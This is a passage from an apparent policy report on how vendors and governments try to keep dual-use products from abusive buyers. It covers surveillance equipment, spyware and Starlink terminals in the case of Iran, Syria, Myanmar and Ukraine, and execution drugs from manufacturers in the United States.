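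In December 2011, as sanctions made trade with Iran harder, Nokia Siemens Networks said it would take no new business there and would gradually reduce its existing work. Huawei, a Chinese competitor, announced its own limits that month. By then Iran had already found another supplier. Reuters reported in 2012 that ZTE, also Chinese, had agreed in December 2010 to supply MCI's parent company with a system that could monitor landlines, mobile phones and the internet, as part of a €98.6 million contract. By that account, Iran replaced a supplier of voice interception with one that could do much more, within about eighteen months of the first supplier's halt.

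In March 2012, the European Union adopted a rule requiring exporters to get permission before selling Iran listed monitoring equipment, including tools for deep packet inspection, which reads the content of internet traffic as well as its addresses. Officials had to refuse if they had reasonable grounds to think Iran's government would use the equipment to monitor or intercept communications. The EU had adopted similar rules for Syria that January. These rules stopped one European company from taking business that another had given up, but they did not apply to ZTE.

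### Blue Coat devices in Syria

Blue Coat Systems, a Californian company, made appliances that filter and log web traffic, which offices use to block malicious sites. In October 2011 the activist group Telecomix published logs showing that the Syrian authorities were using them on the country's internet users. The United States already banned almost all exports to Syria, so neither the law nor the company's own policy permitted the sale.

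The appliances went through Computerlinks FZCO, a Dubai company that was Blue Coat's authorised distributor in the Middle East. In three transactions between about October 2010 and May 2011, it sent about $1.4 million of equipment and software to Syria, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013). It told Blue Coat that the goods were for Iraq and Afghanistan (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dubai firm fined $2.8 million for shipping Blue Coat monitoring gear*). A second middleman delivered them to the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. In at least one case, Computerlinks knowingly gave technical support meant to help Syria monitor individual users and stop them getting round censorship, according to the digital rights group EFF.

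BIS put the second middleman on the Entity List in December 2011. In 2013 Computerlinks agreed to pay $2.8 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, and to undergo independent audits. BIS's charging documents support Blue Coat's claim that its distributor had deceived it, and Export Law Blog says the documents show a systematic effort to lie.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Blue Coat's appliances sent automatic status messages to the company, which said it did not monitor where the messages came from. Blue Coat could have learned from them within weeks that appliances sold for Iraq were running in Damascus. A seller has to check such data to enforce a rule about end users, and in 2011 Blue Coat had no routine for doing so. Once the diversion was public, the company stopped supporting the devices, but it could not disable them remotely.

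BIS controlled the equipment in this case on national security, anti-terrorism and encryption grounds, none of which concerned the surveillance of citizens. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, counted 61 Blue Coat appliances on public or government networks in countries with poor human rights records, according to Privacy International's *US government cracks down on surveillance technology reseller*. Many of those countries were under no American embargo.

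### The 2013 Wassenaar entries

Cases like these persuaded European governments to seek controls based on what a product does. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two entries to their common control list:

| | Intrusion software | Internet surveillance systems |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Britain | France |
| What it covers | Systems, software and know-how for creating, delivering or operating programs that evade a device's defences and then take data or run outside instructions | Systems for national-scale networks that extract and index the content of traffic, search it by a person's identifiers and map that person's contacts |
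| What it leaves out | The intruding program itself, and ordinary tools such as debuggers | Equipment designed for marketing or for managing the quality of a network |

The first entry does not cover the intruding program itself, partly because anyone who took an infected phone abroad would otherwise be exporting the program. The second entry covers only systems that have all the listed functions. Its exception for network quality is important because equipment that speeds up video calls can also slow down or block a news site.

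Security researchers objected mainly to the first entry, which covered technology for developing intrusion software. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw, to prove to the maker that it is real. An exploit could count as such technology, so a researcher in Texas might need a licence to warn a company in Germany. Under the rule on deemed exports, a security firm might also need one to discuss an attack with employees who were foreign nationals.

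In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule that would have required licences for every destination except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. That autumn HP withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was not sure it could legally handle the contestants' exploits. Supporters of the control replied that governments had aimed it at commercial spyware platforms and would license accordingly. That was probably the intention, but researchers had to plan around the wording.

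The United States dropped the draft and renegotiated with its partners. In December 2017 Wassenaar members exempted information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and they narrowed the software wording to cover only programs that command and control the intrusion. American rules followed in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and included a licence exception for most legitimate security work.

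The 2013 entry gave Italy the power to block exports by Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, but at first did little to restrain the company. Italy granted it a general export licence in 2015. That July, a hacker published the company's internal files, which showed sales to Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy withdrew the general licence in 2016 and required a separate one for each sale outside the EU.

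### Telenor's exit from Myanmar

A network operator keeps far more control over how its equipment is used than an equipment maker does, because it employs the engineers and holds the customer records. Telenor, a telecommunications group majority-owned by the Norwegian state, ran one of Myanmar's largest mobile networks, with more than 18 million users. After the army seized power on 1 February 2021, it ordered operators to block services and activate equipment for intercepting calls and data. Telenor said that activating the interception equipment would breach European and Norwegian sanctions, and in July it announced the sale of the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million.

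Myanmar's government had to approve Telenor's sale of its Myanmar unit to M1, so it could influence who would own the unit. The regulator required M1 to bring in a local majority owner, according to RTTNews' *Telenor Myanmar Unit's Sale Approved by Myanmar Authorities*. Telenor's contract was with M1 alone, but it confirmed to the regulator that M1 was free to take a partner. The partner was Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate that SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* describes as closely linked to the military. The sale closed in March 2022, and the new owners received the network and its records of who had called whom.

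In July 2021, SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, filed a complaint about Telenor on behalf of 474 Myanmar civil society organisations. It filed the complaint with Norway's contact point for the OECD guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for companies. The complainants argued that Telenor had not properly checked M1, whose owner had investment ties to the military, and that the sale would endanger users and activists (The New Arab's *OECD accepts Burmese CSO complaint over sale to M1 Group*). Mediation produced an interim agreement in 2022 but eventually failed.

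In its comments on the end of mediation, Telenor (2024) called the sale of its Myanmar business "the least detrimental option". The alternatives were bad. If Telenor had stayed, its staff would have had to run the interception system for the army, which could have punished them if the company refused. Closing the network would have cut off millions of people and left the masts and servers for the authorities to seize. Telenor did not profit much from the sale, which it expected to reduce its cash by about 1.5 billion kroner, or $173 million (Light Reading's *Telenor bids final farewell to Myanmar*).

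The defence is weaker on the customer records. Telenor could have kept fewer records from the day of the coup or deleted old ones before the handover, though local law and the threat to employees made either step risky. It could also have agreed with M1 in advance on the local partner. Once Telenor had announced its exit, it had little leverage over the government whose permission it needed.

By the four outcomes used in this report, Telenor complied with its own refusal, but the refusal did not keep anything from the army for long. Ooredoo, the Qatari group that owned another large network, agreed to sell its Myanmar business in September 2022. The other two operators were a state-owned company and Mytel, in which the army held a stake.

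### Sandvine, from Belarus to the Entity List

Sandvine, founded in Canada, makes equipment for deep packet inspection. Internet providers use it to recognise and prioritise types of traffic, but it can also block them. After Belarus's disputed presidential election in August 2020, the authorities cut off much of the internet, and Bloomberg reported that they had used Sandvine's equipment. Executives at first told staff that the company did not want to act as the world's police. In September, Sandvine cancelled its contract, saying that someone had added custom code to its product to block information during the election.

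The cancellation came after the shutdown, and it ended updates and technical support but did not remove the equipment. Losing updates matters more for this product than for a milling machine, because apps change constantly and a system without updates gradually stops recognising them.

The Belarus case did not lead Sandvine to change its wider policy. In 2023 Citizen Lab reported that someone had used a Sandvine device on an Egyptian network to redirect Ahmed Eltantawy's phone to a site that would install spyware. Eltantawy, a former member of parliament, was planning to run for president. In February 2024 BIS added Sandvine to the Entity List, saying that customers had used the company's products to monitor and censor the web on a mass scale and to target human rights activists.

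Eight months later BIS took Sandvine off the list. By then the company had left 32 countries that BIS considered non-democratic and was leaving 24 more, according to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*. Its other changes included a committee to vet business decisions, monitoring for misuse in the remaining markets, and a human rights subcommittee of the board (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Sandvine (2024) said it would sell only in democratic countries. The company now trades as AppLogic Networks.

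Sandvine is the clearest case so far of a state changing a vendor's own sales restrictions by threatening its supplies. Four years of press reports and research had led the company to cancel one contract, but the listing led it to withdraw from dozens of markets in under a year. Commerce official Matthew Borman said the delisting showed how the list could "shape corporate behavior in favor of human rights". *Proceed with caution* (2024), by Access Now, a digital rights group that had campaigned against Sandvine, welcomed the reforms but warned against removing companies from the list before anyone could see whether their promises would last. BIS can list Sandvine again, but until it does, the main check on the new policy is the company's own committee.

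Sandvine also describes its product as a tool for network quality, a purpose the 2013 Wassenaar entry excludes. BIS could use the Entity List to act against the company without first deciding whether its equipment met a technical definition. There is little evidence on whether Sandvine's withdrawal kept the technology from governments. Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of censorship in the countries it left, and other companies sell deep packet inspection.

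### NSO Group and Pegasus

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, infects a phone, often without any action by its owner, and gives the operator access to messages, calls, the camera and the microphone. NSO sells only to government agencies, and Israel's defence ministry must license each export. In 2019 NSO adopted a human rights policy. Under it, staff scored each prospective customer's country and agency for risk, a committee could refuse the sale, and the contract limited use to cases of serious crime and terrorism. NSO said in its 2021 transparency report that this process had led it to reject more than $300 million of business and cut off five customers since 2016.

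Only NSO could check those figures. In July 2021 a group of news organisations, working with Amnesty International, reported that NSO's clients had targeted journalists, activists and politicians in many countries. In November BIS put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on the Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explained that the listing carried a presumption that BIS would deny licences. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported the same month that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37.

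The listing hurt NSO. It struggled to make its debt payments, it laid off staff in 2022, and a sale to the American defence contractor L3Harris collapsed after the White House objected. NSO did not change course as fully as Sandvine did, perhaps because Sandvine could give up its authoritarian customers and still sell to ordinary telephone companies. NSO sells only to police forces and intelligence services, the kind of customers its critics worry about.

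NSO was still on the Entity List at the end of 2025, after American investors had bought control of it. In October 2025 a federal judge barred it from targeting users of WhatsApp, whose servers it had used to deliver Pegasus, but cut the punitive damages awarded by a jury from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). In September 2026 Citizen Lab confirmed its first Pegasus infection of the year, during a wave of spyware attacks on Serbian activists (Starks (2026), in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*). An infected phone does not show which government ordered the attack, but Serbia was not one of the 37 countries on Israel's 2021 list.

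How much NSO can see of its customers' surveillance is disputed. NSO has always said that only its customers operate Pegasus and that its employees have no access to the intelligence gathered. On 2 December 2026, Polish prime minister Donald Tusk said that NSO "had full access" to what the previous Polish government had collected with Pegasus. He gave no evidence in that statement, and NSO did not respond to reporters. The day before, Polish prosecutors had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus (Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*).

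Amnesty International made a narrower claim, based on NSO's internal documents, that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitors customers' systems. If so, NSO, like Blue Coat, could have noticed some misuse while it was happening. NSO has a legal reason to deny this, since a company that can see abuse has more trouble disclaiming responsibility for it.

Even if NSO refused every abusive government, those governments could still buy spyware from other companies. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries connected to the spyware market, though many are investors, suppliers or holding companies, so the number of rival products is far smaller.

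### Europe's due-diligence duty and the Pall Mall Process

Article 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers products that appear on no control list but are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data or communications. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority warns it that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter learns through its own due diligence that the buyer intends such a use, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

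This would change the result in the hypothetical order from the first section, where an interior ministry openly wanted to monitor citizens' online activity and American rules let the manufacturer ship the equipment. A European manufacturer would have to report the order if the equipment met the definition of covert surveillance.

The duty depends on what the company's due diligence finds, so a company that checks badly may not have to report a sale that a more careful company would have to report. The European Commission tried to close this gap with guidelines published in October 2024. Under them, awareness requires positive knowledge, and a mere possibility of misuse is not enough, but an exporter must take active steps to inform itself. National authorities still have to judge whether a given company has done so. During the negotiations, the European Parliament had wanted stronger human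 rights wording, while industry had worried about losing sales to competitors outside the EU.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with commercial spyware and hacking services. About two dozen states signed the opening declaration, and companies and campaign groups also took part. In April 2025 more than twenty governments endorsed a code of practice asking states to use their export licensing powers, set rules for their own agencies' use of such tools, and avoid buying from companies linked to abuse.

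The code is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties. Israel has not endorsed it, and some of the governments that have endorsed it buy spyware themselves. Its most useful provision may be the one on government purchasing, since spyware companies depend on state customers and governments can refuse to buy without a licensing system. The organisers have since begun drafting guidance for the industry.

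### Starlink terminals on both sides of the war

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sells the satellite internet service Starlink. The network needs each terminal's location to serve it, so the company can refuse connections by account, place or speed. SpaceX first restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink early in the war. In September 2022 Musk refused a request to extend coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 the company said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones with Starlink.

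SpaceX did not sell to Russia, but Russian forces were using Starlink for fixed communications by the end of 2023. Musk attributed this to smuggling, according to a Ukrainian news report (УНН, *Маск объяснил, как россияне могли получить Starlink для войны против Украины*, 2026). In December 2025 Russia began guiding drones with Starlink on a large scale, and on 26 January 2026 one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours (Khimich, *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, 2026).

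Since 2 February 2026, Starlink terminals have worked in Ukraine only if their identifiers are on an approved list. Ukrainian officials compile the list, and SpaceX admits or blocks each terminal. Civilians register at post offices and public service centres, while businesses and the armed forces have separate channels. Ukraine's defence ministry soon reported that approved terminals were working, that Russian ones were not, and that it updated the list once a day (Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*).

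A list like this deals with diversion better than any other measure in this report. Export controls on milling machines or chips have to stop the goods at a border, whereas a smuggled Starlink terminal stops working unless someone registers it. Buyers therefore tried to get around the registration requirement. According to Khimich, a Russian agent registered more than 1,000 terminals before Ukraine found out. Khimich argues that a service open to any civilian can never reliably exclude a hostile army. The list did not end Russian use, but made it harder and more dangerous, since someone inside Ukraine now has to register each terminal under a name.

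### Who limited Ukraine's military connections?

On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian units, which had not been warned, found that their military Starlink terminals stopped working when they moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. One corps reported that connections could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, which left drones flying but hard to steer. It said it had cancelled missions (The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026)). The limit affected aircraft that carry supplies to the front and interceptors that shoot down Russian drones.

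Ukraine used both Starlink, the commercial product, and Starshield, a related version for governments. The difference matters for who was responsible for the limits on service. Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, describes Starshield as under US government control and in use for offensive operations. Musk said that the American military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield had come from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Telegraph reported that Musk had started it himself. President Trump denied that the White House was involved.

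Ukraine's president, Zelensky, saw the limits as retaliation for his refusal to stop strikes on Russian oil refineries. If so, they were poorly targeted, because Starlink does not work inside Russia and the drones that hit refineries use other links. Xinhua's *Ukraine says SpaceX restricts military Starlink services, disrupting drone missions* (2026) reported that on 15 October Ukraine said it was holding back from energy targets for now out of respect for Trump. The pause is weak evidence that the limits changed Ukraine's conduct, because Trump had announced a halt to such attacks three days before the limits appeared.

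Full speed returned on 24 October. On 12 November Ukraine reported that the speed cap was back in occupied parts of the country, while SpaceX told Axios, "There has been no change" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026)). The limits delayed and disrupted the operations of Ukrainian forces, who had no ready substitute and began looking for one (Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026)).

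American critics objected to leaving such a decision to one company. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned of an "enormous risk" to the United States if Musk had slowed the service (Carter (2026), *Warren warns of 'enormous risk' to US if Musk throttled Starshield*). Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, wanted sole government control of Starshield and more money for competing satellite makers. Government control would make clear who is responsible, but it would not have helped Ukraine this time if Reuters' sources are right that the government gave the order. A competing network would give Ukraine an alternative, though building one takes years.

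An ordinary licensing decision produces a document with a date and an official's name. By contrast, a month after SpaceX's first limit, Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons were still asking the company who had authorised it, which areas it covered and which limits remained. They gave SpaceX until 30 November to answer.

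## Can manufacturers keep a product from a government that wants it? The case of execution drugs

Of the 1,238 executions in the United States between 1976 and early 2011, 1,064 were by lethal injection, according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. States generally gave three drugs in turn: sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic; pancuronium bromide, which paralyses the muscles; and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. All three had ordinary medical uses, so a manufacturer that stopped selling them altogether would have harmed patients. Most manufacturers tried instead to keep selling to everyone except executioners. This meant refusing state governments, which could order medicines through their own pharmacies and change the law when a supplier objected.

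### How sodium thiopental disappeared

Abbott Laboratories told prison departments as early as 2001 that it did not want Pentothal, its brand of thiopental, used in executions. Hospira, which took over the drug, objected similarly in March 2010. Reprieve, a London-based group that campaigns against the death penalty, includes both statements in its collection *Exposing the myth of the "humane execution"*. Neither company limited who could buy the drug, and prisons went on buying it.

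Hospira was the only American manufacturer of thiopental. In 2009 it ran short because of problems at its raw-material suppliers, and American drug inspectors found deficiencies at its ageing North Carolina factory. It planned to move production to Liscate in Italy, but the Italian parliament said Hospira could make thiopental there only if it kept the drug out of executions, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011). Italian officials also threatened to hold the company liable, the law professor Corinna Lain writes in *Lethal Injection Then and Now*. Hospira could not promise to control where every vial went, and in January 2011 it gave up the drug, which cut off hospitals as well as prisons.

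Some states had already found another source. Dream Pharma, which worked from a small office in West London, supplied six of them, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. British officials at first refused to restrict exports because thiopental had legitimate medical uses. They changed their minds in November 2010, after campaigners showed that American prisons were among the buyers (Hot Air's *Can Europe end the death penalty in America?* (2014), quoting The Atlantic). A government spokesman said that Britain's only trade in the drug with the United States was for executions. The ban therefore did not deprive American patients of treatment, so it was much easier to impose than a ban on a drug that American hospitals bought from Britain.

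In March 2012 a federal judge ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, had broken the law by letting foreign thiopental into the country without the required checks. The ruling closed most of the remaining import route.

### Lundbeck's single distributor and the EU's licence requirement

States switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use to treat severe seizures and vets use to put animals down. By spring 2012, twelve states had used it in 47 executions, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. Lundbeck, the Danish company that made the version approved for people, at first doubted that it could do anything about the executions. Its spokesman told The World (2016) that American doctors may use an approved drug however they see fit, and that only the states could end executions.

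In July 2011 Lundbeck nevertheless announced that it would stop supplying prisons in states that were carrying out lethal injections. Nessuno tocchi Caino (2011), an Italian group opposed to the death penalty, published the announcement. Lundbeck replaced its distributors with one, Cardinal Health, which shipped orders directly to hospitals and clinics. Buyers had to promise in writing not to use the drug for executions or resell it for that purpose. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, manufacturers shipped about 9 per cent of their products directly, mostly drugs that were expensive or in low demand. An industry consultant told the magazine that the system also protected Lundbeck, because the company could prove it had done what it could.

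Lundbeck sold the drug to Akorn, an American company, in December 2011, on the condition that Akorn not sell it for executions. This condition avoided what happened when Nokia Siemens Networks sold its monitoring-centre business and the buyer went on supplying governments that Nokia Siemens Networks might have refused.

The restriction came too late to stop states from stockpiling. Texas had enough pentobarbital for the seven executions it had scheduled for the rest of 2012, and Oklahoma had enough for three more. But the drug kept for only about 18 months.

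Since 2005 the European Union had banned exports of equipment with no practical use except capital punishment or torture, such as gallows and electric chairs, and required a licence for some goods that also had other uses. In December 2011, the month of the sale to Akorn, it added thiopental, pentobarbital and similar anaesthetics to the licensed goods. An exporter had to apply to its national authority, which had to refuse if it had reasonable grounds to think the buyer would use the drug in an execution. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *Could obstacles to lethal injection lead to an end*, described a slow review of every shipment of a potential "dual use" medicine. Lain calls the measure an export ban, but hospitals could still buy the drugs. Since 2016 a general authorisation has covered exports to many countries that have abolished the death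 penalty.

### How a restricted-distribution contract works

American prisons normally order medicine from a wholesaler rather than the manufacturer, often under a contract that covers many state institutions. To keep a drug from executioners, a manufacturer therefore has to control what its wholesalers do.

More than a dozen manufacturers had introduced such controls by 2016. Pfizer, the last of the big companies to do so, had never been known to supply execution drugs until it bought Hospira in 2015, as The Intercept (2016) pointed out. Pfizer (2016) set out a system that shows the usual steps:

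1. The manufacturer names the drugs. Pfizer listed seven, including the sedative midazolam, potassium chloride and several muscle relaxants.
2. It sells them only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, which must promise not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections.
3. Government buyers must certify that they will use the drugs only for prescribed patient care and will not pass them to anyone else.
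4. The manufacturer monitors distribution for breaches.
5. If the drug turns up in an execution stockpile, the manufacturer asks the prison for assurances, then demands the drug back, and may sue.

The terms vary in strength. In 2013 Teva, an Israeli company, only asked buyers of the anaesthetic propofol to use their "best efforts" to keep it from prisons. Akorn said in 2015 that it would not accept direct orders from prison departments for any product. Prisons also treat sick inmates, so a complete refusal can deny those inmates medicine. Pfizer's certificate avoids this problem but relies on the buyer's honesty.

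Manufacturers had financial reasons to tighten their terms. Lain reports that in 2014 investors sold $70 million of Mylan shares because the company could not guarantee that its drugs would not be used in executions.

### Where the drugs got through

Virginia obtained Mylan's muscle relaxant rocuronium bromide from Cardinal Health, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, which tracks American executions. In October 2015, Mylan said it had sent a prison department several letters, received no reply and demanded its product back. It then added a ban on sales for executions to its distributors' contracts. In 2017, Pfizer asked Nebraska to return drugs, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017) reported that the state had not revealed its source.

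Arkansas shows how little a contract could do against a determined state. In April 2017 it scheduled seven executions within eleven days because its drugs were about to expire. McKesson, a large distributor, sued, saying the prison department had made its order look like one for patients by using its medical director's licence and having the drugs delivered to a health-care facility. A judge temporarily barred the state from using the drugs. The Arkansas Supreme Court lifted that order, removed the judge from the case and then lifted a second order from his replacement. The state executed four men in eight days. Lain says it used McKesson's drugs.

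In 2018 Alvogen won a trial court order barring Nevada from using its midazolam in an execution. Nevada had bought the drug on its chief medical officer's licence and sent it to an address more than 200 miles from the prison, and the court found that the state had acted in bad faith. Nevada appealed, but the prisoner killed himself and the drugs expired, so no higher court settled the matter. Three years later Hikma, another manufacturer, accused Nevada of buying its drugs for executions, and those also expired unused. Because the drugs have a short shelf life, a manufacturer may only need to delay an execution for a few months to keep its product from being used, even if it never wins in court.

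Manufacturers' controls still fail at times. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Texas records from 2024 and 2025 list some pentobarbital with the "beyond-use" dates that pharmacies put on drugs they mix themselves, and some with the expiry dates that manufacturers print. The expiry dates suggest that Texas bought factory-made pentobarbital, although both American manufacturers, Hikma and Sagent, forbid such sales. State officials blacked out the supplier's name.

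### What states used instead

An execution takes very little pentobarbital. Tennessee and the federal government use a 5-gram dose, and if all 47 executions in 2025 had used that dose, they would have required 235 grams in total. A prison can get enough for several executions from one willing pharmacist. By contrast, export controls on chips can work partly because a competitive AI model takes thousands of them, so a smuggler has to move a lot of hardware.

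Many states therefore turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and face less federal oversight than manufacturers. Alabama asked about 30 pharmacies, and all refused. The compounding pharmacists' association discouraged its members from taking part in executions. Texas, however, found a supplier, which had multiple drug-enforcement violations, according to Bedard's *NPR Investigation Reveals Supplier of Texas Execution Drugs* (2025). Nebraska tried to buy from an Indian businessman with no pharmaceutical background, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

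The federal government also spent years struggling to find pentobarbital, and obtained its first batch of the active ingredient in October 2018. It then carried out 13 executions in 2020 and 2021. The Intercept (2024) reported that Absolute Standards, which news reports had linked to those executions, had stopped making the drug. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his attorney general to help states get enough drugs for lethal injections.

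Execution drugs are expensive when states can find them. Texas has spent more than $775,000 on them since October 2024. If that money bought only the vials in the released records, which are enough for eight executions, the drugs cost nearly $97,000 per execution. Indiana spent $1.175 million in two years, including $600,000 on two doses that expired unused. Idaho spent $200,000 on drugs and used none of them.

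Other states adopted execution methods that do not depend on drug companies. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and Louisiana followed in March 2025. South Carolina uses a firing squad as well as lethal injection.

States also made their suppliers harder to identify. Every state that has executed anyone since 2010 has adopted a law or policy that keeps details of executions secret. In Arkansas, recklessly revealing which companies' drugs the state uses is a felony punishable by up to six years in prison. Officials say secrecy protects suppliers from threats, although the Death Penalty Information Center says researchers have never found evidence of credible threats. TMZ's *Christa Pike* (2026) reported that Tennessee asked a judge in November 2026 not to make it name its pentobarbital supplier, which prison officials said feared harassment.

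Secrecy hampers manufacturers most at the last two steps of their contracts. Mylan could demand its drug back only because it learned which prison department had bought it. Under the new secrecy laws, a company may learn that a prison has its product only through a lawsuit, a leaked document or an official's mistake.

### Did the restrictions reduce executions?

The yearly totals below come from the Death Penalty Information Center's database, except for 2026. Miller and Mesa (2026), in *Map of States With Most Executions*, found 153 executions from the start of 2022 to November 2026. Subtracting the 2022–2025 totals leaves 39 for 2026.

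| Year | Executions | Supply of drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | No restrictions |
| 2009 | 52 | Hospira runs short of thiopental |
| 2011 | 43 | Hospira leaves; Lundbeck and the EU restrict pentobarbital |
| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer introduces its controls |
| 2021 | 11 | Some states without drugs; pandemic; federal pause |
| 2024 | 25 | Several states find pentobarbital |
| 2025 | 47 | Nitrogen, firing squads and bought pentobarbital |
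| 2026, to November | 39 | Much the same |

Executions fell by more than half between 2011 and 2016, as the restrictions spread, but they had already fallen by nearly half between 1999 and 2009, when prisons could buy the drugs freely. Juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, down from well over 100 a year in the 2000s to 26 in 2024, according to JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024).

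Nobody appears to have published an estimate that separates the effect of the drug shortage on executions from the effect of fewer new death sentences. Prisoners usually spend well over a decade on death row, so a fall in new sentences takes years to reduce executions, whereas a state without drugs has to stop at once or change its method. Lawsuits complicate the comparison, since many of them challenged the substitutes that states had chosen because of the shortage. The law professor Eric Berger observed that executions had stopped in numerous states, often because of problems with lethal injection, even though the Supreme Court was letting states use almost any protocol.

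The evidence of a shortage is clearer in individual states. Indiana executed nobody between 2009 and 2024, and its governor said the state had spent seven years trying to obtain drugs. It resumed executions once it had pentobarbital. Louisiana ended a 15-year pause when it adopted nitrogen. South Carolina and Utah also resumed executions in 2024 after more than a decade. New death sentences cannot explain why these states started again, because the number of new sentences was still close to its lowest level in decades.

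Access to drugs does not explain every pause in executions. Ohio's governor stopped them in 2019 over fears that the injection caused severe suffering, and California's governor stopped them that year because he opposed the death penalty. Access to drugs also does not explain most of the recent rise. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025) counts 19 executions in Florida in 2025, up from one the year before, and attributes the increase to the governor's decision to sign more death warrants. The total in the rest of the country rose from 24 to 28.

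The restrictions probably caused years of delay in several states and some of the fall in executions between 2011 and 2016. Lain writes that lethal injection has "brought the death penalty to its knees", which is hard to reconcile with the number of executions in 2025, the highest since 2009. Florida's 20th execution of 2026, in November, set a state record. The number of prisoners awaiting execution also matters less than it may seem. In *America is seeing an uptick in executions*, Lotz (2026) quotes the Center's director as doubting that executions will return to the levels of the 1990s, because most capital juries now choose life sentences. Those sentences will limit the number of executions in later years, whatever happens to the drugs.

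### Was it the companies or the European governments?

Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, argue that European governments were the real cause of the shortage, though it looks like the work of drug companies with scruples. For decades those governments had tried and failed to persuade the United States to give up the death penalty through treaties and diplomacy. They had more effect when they stopped their exporters from selling the drugs. On this account, a European norm affected American executions through the market while the Supreme Court was still arguing about whether foreign opinion should count.

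Abbott's letter in 2001 and Hospira's objection in March 2010 did not stop prisons from buying thiopental. The drug first ran short in 2009 because of manufacturing problems at Hospira that were unrelated to Europe. But Italy's condition then led Hospira to stop making the drug permanently, and Britain's ban cut off a replacement supply before distribution controls were introduced.

The argument is less convincing for the later controls. European law did not govern what Pfizer or Akorn sold from American factories to American wholesalers, and by 2016 the companies had their own reasons to refuse, such as investor pressure, bad publicity and lawsuits over failed executions. Campaigners also deserve some credit for showing the British government where its exports were going, and Reprieve helped manufacturers design their controls. Most plausibly, governments turned a temporary shortage into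 a lasting one and drew attention to where prisons got their drugs, and companies then kept up the restriction because being known as an execution supplier had become bad for business.

### The objection about suffering

Critics of the restrictions say they made executions crueller by pushing states towards untested drugs and badly regulated pharmacies. The evidence partly supports them. The Death Penalty Information Center says experiments with new drugs and combinations led to more botched executions. Riley (2017) notes in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs* that the hurdles to getting the drugs also affected patients who wanted them for a legal assisted death.

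But Lain argues that prisoners were already suffering under lethal injection before companies stopped supplying thiopental, and that nobody had been able to prove it. A 2020 study of autopsies found that 84 per cent showed fluid in the lungs, a sign that the prisoner may have felt suffocated. Some failures have little to do with which drug the state uses. In September 2026 Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee, and her lawyers say the drug probably pooled in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream. The governor ordered an outside review, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026). In November staff in Texas struggled to find a vein in Reinaldo Dennes, who begged them to kill him, his spiritual adviser told Newsweek.

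The quality of the drug matters when the supplier is secret. The governor of Indiana refused to delay Jeffrey Weisheit's execution in November 2026 after Weisheit's lawyers and a group of state lawmakers asked him to because of concerns about the supplier, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026).

### Should companies decide penal policy?

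State officials object that voters and courts have approved capital punishment and that a company should not be able to block it. When McKesson sued, Arkansas's attorney general accused drug companies of using last-minute litigation to obstruct lawful executions. In the Alvogen case, Nevada's lawyer told the court that "the death penalty is effectively dead" if businesses could bring such suits.

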